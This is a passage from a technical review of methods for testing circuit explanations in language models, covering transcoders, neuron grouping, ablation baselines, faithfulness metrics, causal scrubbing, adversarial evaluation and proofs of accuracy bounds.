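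Collapsing a feature's copies across layers can give wrong predictions, however, when two features reinforce each other. Suppose an early Copenhagen feature has an activity of 1.0 and activates a Denmark feature, which adds 0.2 to a later Copenhagen feature, bringing it to 1.2. If we suppress Denmark, the later Copenhagen activity falls to 1.0. In the collapsed version, one early feature writes the full 1.2 to the later layers and no arrow runs from Denmark back to Copenhagen, so it predicts that suppressing Denmark will leave Copenhagen unchanged.

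The two graphs therefore show different causal relationships. If the original model works in rounds, expanding the short graph's boxes won't reveal those rounds. An abstract but accurate drawing could put both kinds of feature in one box labeled "Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other". To find out which graph is right, a researcher could suppress the Denmark features partway through the original model's computation and measure the later Copenhagen activity.

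*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder rewrote a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behavior. This example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real language models, but a short path in a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model itself takes few steps.

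### Testing the names and the groups

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both grouping and naming for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested the results. For each neuron, they recorded how much each input token contributed to its activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. They compared neurons on both records and combined the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions.

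With 64 groups, almost no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under simpler clustering methods. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand, so the borders between boxes partly depend on that choice.

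To test a name, the researchers gave a description of the group to a second language model and had it predict the group's scores. They graded each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. They used eight groups that people had selected earlier for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For inputs, a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and a language model's 0.774. For outputs, the averages were 0.648 and 0.812. The language model had an advantage, since the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts for each group. Even so, its averages correspond to only about 60 to 66% of the variation in the groups' scores.

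This is much better than asking whether a name sounds right, but the second model predicts the average profile of a group, so the score can't show whether the members differ. The score also covers only the prompts in the dataset. If the dataset's only sums ending in 5 had been 6-and-9 pairs, the test would not have caught the wrong label in the addition example.

The other test is to change a whole group's activity and see whether the output changes as the group's name suggests. For the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without the group "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both results fit the names. Changing most groups on their own had little effect.

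The researchers then studied a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. They set groups to zero or doubled their activity:

| Name of the group | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

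The first group does what its name suggests. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. It was already active, yet doubling its activity still tripled the rate, so treating a group as either on or off is risky. The third group's name seems wrong, or at least misleading, because removing a safety deflection should not have stopped the harmful answers. Arora and colleagues think the fourth group relates to following instructions in general. Steering can show that a group matters even when its name is wrong, so the name should be tested as well as the effect.

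A large group might also matter simply because it is large, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares named groups with matched random ones. It does this only for two-step factual questions in one model, and does not compare its groups with those from another grouping method.

### One drawing for many prompts

All these drawings start from single prompts. To describe a task, researchers need a schema with slots that different words can fill. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, build such schemas for circuits of heads and MLPs. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills a slot called Subject. In another prompt "Black Plague" fills the same slot, although it has more words. The method scores each edge at each token position, adds up the scores that belong to the same slots, and averages over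 the prompts:

slot score = average over prompts of (sum of the edge's scores within the slots)

On the task of completing a year range, circuits that kept the slots apart were about as faithful as circuits that ignored position, and had orders of magnitude fewer edges. But the formula hides variation within a slot and between prompts. An edge that scores +0.6 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half averages +0.1, the same as an edge that always scores +0.1.

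The choice of slots can also affect how faithful a circuit is. A language model given no information about which tokens mattered to the network put all four digits of the starting year into one slot. When given that information, it split the year into its first two and last two digits, as people did. This split makes sense because only the last two digits determine which completions are late enough. When the whole year was in one slot, small circuits were less faithful.

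Slots must also come in the same order in every prompt. If one slot is for the indirect object and another is for the subject, an indirect-object prompt that begins "When Mary and John" therefore needs a different schema from one that begins "When John and Mary". For both the year task and the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so these schemas don't describe its failures.

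Even a well-chosen schema can average over different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behavior on the other. For some pairs, including indirect-object pairs in all three models, both circuits failed in this way.

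Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, finds that circuits for single indirect-object prompts fall into distinct clusters, and that the heads receive different signals in each cluster. Across languages, the model reuses heads, but the signals between them are often specific to one language. A drawing that lists only the heads could look the same in all these cases.

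Other parts keep the same function when the prompt changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for heads whose output names the kind of answer a task needs. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or an instruction. One head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced words related to "cities" for both versions of the country-capital task, but words related to "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. "Names the kind of answer" is a better label for this head than "cities" because it still applies when the task changes.

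A schema can also hold across prompts because its parts are involved in almost everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but varied far more within it.

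## Choosing what stands in for the dropped parts

To check whether a circuit produces a behavior, researchers run the network and override everything outside the circuit with substitute values. Omitting a part from the diagram therefore means making a false assumption about it in the experiment, and the same circuit gets very different scores depending on which values researchers choose.

### Zero, an average, or another prompt

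A dropped part's activity is commonly replaced with zero, a mean, or a resampled value. Zero removes the part's whole contribution. The mean is the part's average activity over a set of reference prompts, so it keeps only what those prompts share. A resampled value is the part's activity on one other prompt, usually the original with a few words changed so that a different answer is right. It keeps what the two prompts share and replaces the rest with specific information that points to the other answer.

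Take the invented model in which three heads supply 3.0 of a logit difference of 4.0 and fifty small heads supply 0.02 each. The three-head circuit scores anything from 50% to 100%, depending on the substitute:

| Substitute for the fifty small heads | Value of each | Logit difference | Share of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Average over the same prompts | 0.02 | 4.0 | 100% |
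| Value from an opposed prompt, where "John" is right | −0.02 | 2.0 | 50% |

The 100% is the least informative of the three. If we replaced all 53 heads with these averages, the total would still be 4.0, so a circuit with nothing in it would also score 100%. Wang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the task's own sentences would have kept useful information, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. The 50% is flawed because it measures how well the three heads perform while fifty others push towards "John", which doesn't happen in the intact model.

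### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit, all based on the average logit difference, F. They write F(M) for the full model and F(C) for the model when only the circuit C runs normally and everything else has a substitute value.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every set K of parts taken from the circuit.
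- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is a set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes F a lot.

"Interpretability in the Wild" explains why a circuit must be complete as well as faithful, using the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit is faithful by itself, but the first alone is incomplete. If it is removed, the full model still works through the second, while a researcher who found only the first has no circuit left. The two together are complete. They are also minimal, even though removing any single part does no harm at first, because once the second circuit is removed, removing a part of the first destroys the behavior.

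A full check of completeness would try every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the full model. They then searched for bad subsets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit recovers 87% of the behavior when left alone, but it can be off by the same amount after some removals. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head accounted for at least 1% of the logit difference in some setting.

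They also scored a circuit with half as many heads as the published one, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit, so it was more faithful. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was much less complete, although the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

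### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the 87% depends on the procedure. They list six choices researchers make in such a test, including the substitute value, the token positions, and whether to override a head's whole output or only particular connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

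Several of these choices moved the score of the indirect-object circuit:

- Overriding connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. When the researchers also kept track of token positions, the median was well over 100%. This version is the closest to what the diagram depicts.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
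- Ignoring token positions lowered it.
- Averaging over more reference sentences raised it.
- Sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary") scored higher than those that name the indirect object first.

Even the method of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 188%, because the second prompt counts as 300%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives much higher scores on their data too. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own difference was close to zero. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the 87% partly reflects the circuit overshooting on some prompts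 and falling short on others.

There is often no single correct procedure, and Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves the position intact, so the circuit can omit the connection, but setting the connection to zero destroys the position, so the circuit must include it.

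An earlier study tested three automatic discovery methods that rely on resampling, using the zero-based circuit as the correct answer, and all three seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

The value that replaces the dropped parts is part of the definition of the behavior being explained. If the indirect-object circuit should include whatever makes the model say a name, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing the other parts with zeros. If the circuit only has to pick the right name once the model is about to say one, they recommend averages, which preserve the model's general tendency to say a name. If a circuit's score is reported as 87% without the substitute value, readers can't tell which of these behaviors it explains.

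### What each direction of testing misses

Researchers can also run the test in two directions. In noising, they run the original prompt and replace one part's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. In denoising, they run the altered prompt and restore one part's original activity. Either way, they keep the parts that change the output. To work out which parts each direction misses, Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted connections into three kinds of gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). In an AND gate, the receiving part responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share.

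| Gate with two inputs | Noising: replace one input | Denoising: restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The receiver stops, so both inputs look important | Nothing happens, so neither does |
| OR | Nothing happens, so neither input looks important | The receiver starts, so both do |
| ADDER | The output changes, so both look important | The output changes, so both do |

Most discovery methods use noising, and therefore lose parts of OR gates. When a method tests connections one at a time, replacing the first input doesn't change the output, so the method leaves it replaced. Replacing the second input then does change the output, so the method keeps the second input. Only the order of testing determines which input ends up in the diagram. Methods that estimate all effects from gradients, without replacing anything, lose both inputs.

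In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that the inputs to an OR gate nearly always do the same job, while the inputs to an AND gate usually do different ones. This fits the name movers and their backups, which can stand in for each other. But the gate labels are approximate. The researchers built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and labeled a connection AND if it appeared only in the first, OR if it appeared only in the second, and ADDER if it appeared in both. If one circuit is larger, some ADDER connections get the wrong label, so the researchers kept the two circuits equal in size and assumed that this was the best alignment.

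Combining both directions gave circuits that varied less between random seeds, and deleting them from the model did more damage than deleting circuits found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit were almost equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult to show that the combined circuits are better. Faithfulness can't be expected to reveal the difference, because a circuit with half of an OR gate reproduces the output as well as one with the whole gate.

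### Many circuits can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many circuits pass the same test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could run every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit that fitted the neurons' activity.

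Larger networks had more readings, with the median rising from 38 for two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one reading. In the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits passed the test.

These counts overstate the problem in one respect, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But some of the readings describe different algorithms. In a harder test, Méloux and colleagues checked two candidate algorithms for XOR to see whether changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

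Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so it is unknown how common this is in language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why. They also concede that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control the network. In that case, though, a circuit that passed should not be called *the* circuit for the behavior.

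### Testing every combination

The tests so far give each dropped part one substitute and apply all the substitutes together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule that the output should stay the same whichever dropped parts they switch off, whether fully or partly. If two parts cancel each other out, an ordinary test allows both to be dropped, but the stricter rule requires keeping both, because switching off only one changes the output.

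The parts in this method are pieces of the network's weights. The researchers approximate each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which measures how strongly its input points in direction v and writes that amount in direction u. A separate matrix holds whatever the sum misses. The researchers applied this to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

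A second network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (free to go) to 1 (has to stay). A test may then run the subcomponent at any strength m with

g ≤ m ≤ 1

In the simplest test, each subcomponent's strength m equals g, so all the unimportant ones are off at once. Another test draws the strengths at random. In the adversarial test, an optimization procedure takes several steps towards the permitted strengths that do the most damage. The researchers train the subcomponents under both random and adversarial strengths. They have to decide how hard to search for a damaging combination, but they don't have to choose between a zero, an average and a resampled value, because no activity from another prompt is used.

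Bushnaq and colleagues show why the simplest test is not enough by describing a worthless decomposition that passes it. The decomposition has one component for each training prompt, which produces the network's output on that prompt and is marked as unimportant on all others. With the unimportant components switched off, the output matches the network's perfectly, but the components are only a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The stricter test rules this out because a component made up for one prompt would interfere when it runs on another.

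The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second, running both sets together should still give the right output on each prompt. Otherwise, circuits that each explain a single prompt might never combine into an explanation of the whole network.

### Closing an angle bracket

The researchers then pruned the subcomponents further to explain single predictions. For one prompt, "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. Pruning under random and adversarial strengths left a graph of 158 subcomponents. Pruning with only the simplest test left 14, but this smaller graph fails completely under adversarial strengths.

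The small graph is easy to read. The researchers describe a path in it that starts at "<", passes through attention in layer 2 (counting from 0), and reaches MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 that promote ">". The full model also relies on these subcomponents, since removing the two most important ones from it lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then favors other closing symbols, such as ")", as if it could still detect that something was open but not what.

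In the larger graph, attention in layer 1 also carries information from "<" to "v", and this partly triggers the search for an opening symbol in layer 2. Someone who had only the path through the small graph would expect the model to do fine without layer-1 attention. The researchers removed the subcomponents that write the output of layer-1 attention at "v", first from the model and then from the larger graph:

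| What runs without these subcomponents | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| The full model | 0.015 |
| The 158-part graph, adversarial strengths | 0.021 |
| The 158-part graph, simplest test | about 1.000 |

The simplest test suggests that layer-1 attention is irrelevant, but the real model can hardly do the task without it. The adversarial test correctly indicates that this attention matters. But the 0.021 is weaker evidence than its closeness to 0.015 suggests, because the procedure looks for strengths that lower the probability.

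The adversarial test may not account for the whole difference between the graphs' sizes of 14 and 158, because the researchers also set the penalty for keeping parts twice as high for the small graph.

A second example shows the same pattern. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with the simplest test left six subcomponents, which carry the femaleness of "princess" forward and detect a verb that often precedes a pronoun. With these six, the probability rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 under adversarial strengths. Pruning under adversarial strengths left 150 subcomponents, which keep the probability at 0.443. The researchers acknowledge that even this larger graph is missing something.

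### Why beating the network is a bad sign

A circuit that gives the right answer a higher probability than the network does has not reproduced the network's behavior. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which is odds of about 1.4 to 1, while the six subcomponents give odds of 8.5 to 1. The circuit is therefore missing whatever keeps the probability of "her" lower in the full model.

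Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents promote "her" but can't suppress the parts that favor other words. This doesn't matter in the simplest test, where those parts are off too, but in the real network they are on and other subcomponents have to suppress them. A diagram of the six alone therefore misdescribes the model if it is captioned "how the model predicts 'her'", but it is a fair abstraction if captioned "the two strongest paths to 'her'", since the six are almost exactly the main subcomponents on those paths in the larger graph.

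However, outscoring the network does not always show which circuit is worse. The 150-part graph also reaches 1.000 when everything outside it is off. This may be partly because the pruning rewarded a high probability for the correct word and never penalized exceeding the network's own value. Comparing all the output probabilities with the network's would penalize that. The indirect-object circuit's scores above 100% deserve the same suspicion.

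A graph that passes the adversarial test is still not a full explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the model's output from one of their graphs without the model itself. An arrow shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but not how the second would respond if the first changed. Arrows can also understate influence. If a head puts almost all its attention on one token, a tiny change to its query makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the subcomponent that directed the attention there could change the output completely.

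### Whether the adversarial test is too strict

A network can hold many more small circuits than it has neurons, with only a few in use on any prompt. The idle circuits still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. But an adversarial procedure can switch off only the idle circuits that push a logit up, so the noise from the rest adds up and lowers it. To pass this test, an explanation has to include parts that most people would say the network isn't using.

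Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that complete robustness may be undesirable. When they evaluate the whole decomposition, they make the procedure use the same strengths for every prompt in a batch, so it must find flaws that affect many prompts rather than exploit the noise on one. They also suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make. For instance, someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to happen on the exact combination that disrupts the model's output on an unrelated prompt.

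The objection is right about unlimited searches, and the paper's own decomposition would fail one. The KL divergence between its output probabilities and the original model's, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. So the number of parts that "have to stay" depends partly on how long the procedure searches. This is a particular concern for the graphs of single predictions, because with only one prompt there is no batch over which to share the strengths. Some of the 158 subcomponents may be there only to keep the search from exploiting noise.

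The 14-part graph still fails despite this objection. The strongest evidence against its path is that removing a few subcomponents from the real model, without any adversarial search, caused the fall from 0.547 to 0.015. The six-part graph for "her" failed after a search of only four steps. So for this bracket, 14 parts are too few and 158 may be too many. Pruning again with weaker and stronger searches would show which subcomponents stay each time, and ablating the doubtful ones in the real model would show whether the model uses them.

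## Measuring the loss a circuit leaves unexplained

A logit difference needs two competing answers, which most text doesn't have. To test a circuit or replacement model on ordinary text, researchers run it in place of the network and measure how far the prediction loss rises. This rise is the unexplained loss. They usually turn it into a percentage, the fraction of loss recovered:

fraction recovered = (ablated loss − circuit loss) / (ablated loss − model loss)

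The baseline is the ablated loss, measured after overriding everything the circuit is supposed to explain. A circuit scores 0% if its loss is no better than the baseline and 100% if its loss matches the network's.

### How the baseline changes the percentage

Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Its circuit has a loss of 3.4, and the ablated loss is 8.0. The circuit then recovers 4.6 of 5.0 nats, or 92%. If a more destructive ablation raises the ablated loss to 13.0, the same circuit recovers 9.6 of 10.0 nats, or 96%.

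The circuit's loss is 0.4 nats higher than the network's in both cases. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Here it rises from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.49. This is a serious drop in quality that readers could not infer from either percentage.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on the running vector at one layer of GPT-4, then ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE scored 98.2% against a baseline that sets the vector to zero. But zeroing the vector does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

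### Stating the gap as training compute

Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE in place. They found that it would take 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

The two figures differ so much because loss falls very slowly late in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits the loss as a function of training compute C with

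L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is a floor that more compute can't lower. Suppose aC^b is 1.0 nat at full compute and b is −0.05 (both invented values). With a tenth of the compute, it would be 10^0.05, or 1.12 nats. A gap of only 0.12 nats would then correspond to 90% of the training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues report the same kind of figure for their decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model with a loss of 2.71. The last column below adds the usual percentage, calculated with a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens as the baseline. That guess has a loss of 10.83.

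| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered | Loss recovered against a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The compute figure separates the three versions much more clearly, but it is extremely sensitive near the top, where a gap of 0.01 nats lowers it by almost 18 percentage points. It is also hard to compare across models. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other paper that reports it, the GPT-4 paper, and note that their 8 to 27% is for a whole model while GPT-4's 10% is for a single layer. But their model is much smaller than GPT-4, and they concede that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. They also read the figure off their own model's training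 curve, whereas the GPT-4 figure refers to a separate, weaker model.

### Turning a hypothesis into swaps

A circuit's loss shows whether it contains the right parts, but doesn't show whether they are labeled correctly. In *Causal Scrubbing*, a project of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to test both together. They turn a hypothesis about what each part computes into a list of activity swaps that should not harm the model's performance if the hypothesis is true.

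In their example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C supposedly don't matter. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- A's activity can be swapped between the two inputs, because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
- D's can be swapped too, because both inputs have at least one number above 3 in the first two places.
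- B's can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.
- C can take its activity from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on whatever the part supposedly computes, and for the other parts it picks any input. It then does the same for the parts that feed into these, and runs the network with all the swaps. One run can combine activity from many inputs, up to 51 in one of the researchers' tests. The average loss over many such runs replaces the circuit loss in the formula.

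A vague hypothesis can score higher than a detailed one. If the hypothesis is only that the network as a whole produces the answer, it allows no harmful swaps and scores 100%. In the first test case, a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, the score fell as the hypothesis became more detailed. It was 88% or 84% when the researchers specified how some of the three main heads get their information, and 72% when they specified this for all three.

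The 72% score also depends heavily on the baseline, which was the model's loss after the correct answers were shuffled at random. The model is nearly always certain, so shuffling the answers gives it a high loss of 4.30. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have given a loss of only 0.573. The hypothesis that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, so it would have scored −113% with this constant guess as the baseline.

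The team acknowledged that it should have reported this comparison. It still considered the explanation meaningful because the swaps leave the model overconfident, and it expected that rescaling the outputs would make the result much better than a constant guess. That is plausible, but the team could easily have checked it.

### When 35% is a small gap

The second test case had the opposite problem. A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studied two induction heads in a two-layer model, using tokens after which induction is often helpful. Replacing the two heads' activity with activity from unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the whole range from 0% to 100% was only 0.053 nats wide.

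The researchers first tested the standard account of induction, in which the induction head relies on a previous-token head to find its match. They tested the claims about the head's values, keys and queries separately, then together:

| Claim tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the token itself | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from the token itself | 51% |
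| All three | 35% |

When they let the heads compare the last three tokens, and allowed for earlier heads that attend to repeats of the current token, the score rose to 91%. They then replaced this version with one that scored 86% but specified more about what the earlier heads do, which was a sensible trade.

The 35% score is poor for an account of these two heads, but the account leaves only 0.034 nats unexplained, less than a tenth of the gap in the invented circuit that scored 92%. Against a baseline of 8.0, the same account would have scored 99.6%. A baseline that removes only the parts being explained is therefore a much stricter test than one that ruins the whole network's performance.

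Chan and colleagues list several ways a wrong hypothesis can pass. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. A hypothesis that ignores parts working against the answer may score too high. They also call their method inconsistent, because it allows a swap only if two inputs agree exactly, yet they accept hypotheses that score below 100%. Geiger (2025) has since placed causal scrubbing in a general theory of causal abstraction that includes degrees of faithfulness.

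In a later comment on the post, one of the researchers admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. According to another comment, the results led the team to stop working on interpretability. The same comment suggests that few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. A reply points out that explanations of some toy models, such as one for modular arithmetic, held up quite well.

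### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An average gap of 0.4 nats could come from a gap of 0.4 nats on every token, or from no gap on 95% of tokens and a gap of 8 nats on the other 5%. On that 5%, the circuit would give the right token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the network does. Gaps can also cancel, so a circuit that is 1 nat worse than the network on half the tokens and 1 nat better on the other half recovers exactly 100% of the loss.

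The KL divergence avoids the canceling, because it compares all the output probabilities and is never negative. If the network gives token t the probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the divergence is

KL = sum over tokens of p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) computed this loss for three published circuits to find the worst cases. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the substitute values, giving a million pairs.

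| Circuit and substitute prompts | Mean KL | Largest KL found |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, any substitute prompt | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object, same place and object | 0.59 | about 8.8 |
| Later year ("from the year 1694 to 16"), any substitute prompt | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The second row is the fairest test of the indirect-object circuit because it keeps places and objects the same, and the original explanation of the circuit doesn't mention them. The mean is low, but the worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above it. On the worst prompts, the full model still predicted the right name, while the circuit predicted with high confidence either the subject's name or a name from the substitute prompt.

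With unrestricted substitutes, the worst prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst cases often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suspect that some parts outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. This may be right, but four of their ten worst pairs involve a basketball, and the ten pairs contain only six different sentences.

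The later-year circuit was more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction always matched the model's. These cases were the worst because the prompt had a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, while the substitute values usually came from a prompt with the year 01, which allows almost any answer.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that 1,049 independently sampled prompts are enough to bound the 99th percentile of the KL divergence. The bound is the KL value at the 99.5th percentile of the sample, which is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. It does not limit the KL divergence on the worst 1% of inputs, where someone trying to break the model would look. The newer adversarial test by Bushnaq and colleagues searches for failures across combinations of dropped parts, not across prompts.

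### Outside the test conditions

All of these prompts came from the templates the circuits were meant to explain. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified models still match the originals on other kinds of input. They trained transformers on code completion and on languages of balanced brackets, then simplified the models' internal activity by clustering it or reducing its number of dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on tests of systematic generalization, which require applying the same rules to new kinds of input.

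The original sometimes generalized where the simplified version failed, but in other cases the simplified version did better. The second case is easier to miss, because a researcher who sees a simplified model apply a clean rule to new inputs may conclude that the original follows that rule too. Pruning a circuit on one set of prompts carries the same risk, although these simplifications weren't circuits.

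*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by editing prompts. The researchers collected unexpected behaviors of language models, recorded how the models responded to altered prompts, and had AI agents predict those responses. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools were not circuit diagrams, so the result isn't direct evidence against circuits, but researchers could test circuits the same way.

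### Proving a bound on accuracy

Sampling can't rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Their networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time.

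The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. To turn this into a proof, the researchers write a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and they prove that the bound holds for any weights. For anything the explanation leaves out, the program has to assume the values that would lower accuracy most.

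Without an explanation of how the network works, the program has to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Understanding the network's structure greatly reduces the computation. The researchers prove that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from an input's numbers, it must be right on that input too. These sequences keep the input's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value, so the program has far fewer to check.

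| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what the head does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but bounding related terms separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last row is low because it combines the worst values of two terms, even though it may be impossible for both to occur together. Suppose that one term is 1 when the largest number is 20 and 3 when it is 40, while another is 3 when the largest number is 20 and 1 when it is 40. Their sum is 4 in both cases, but a program that finds the minimum of each term separately has to use 1 + 1 = 2.

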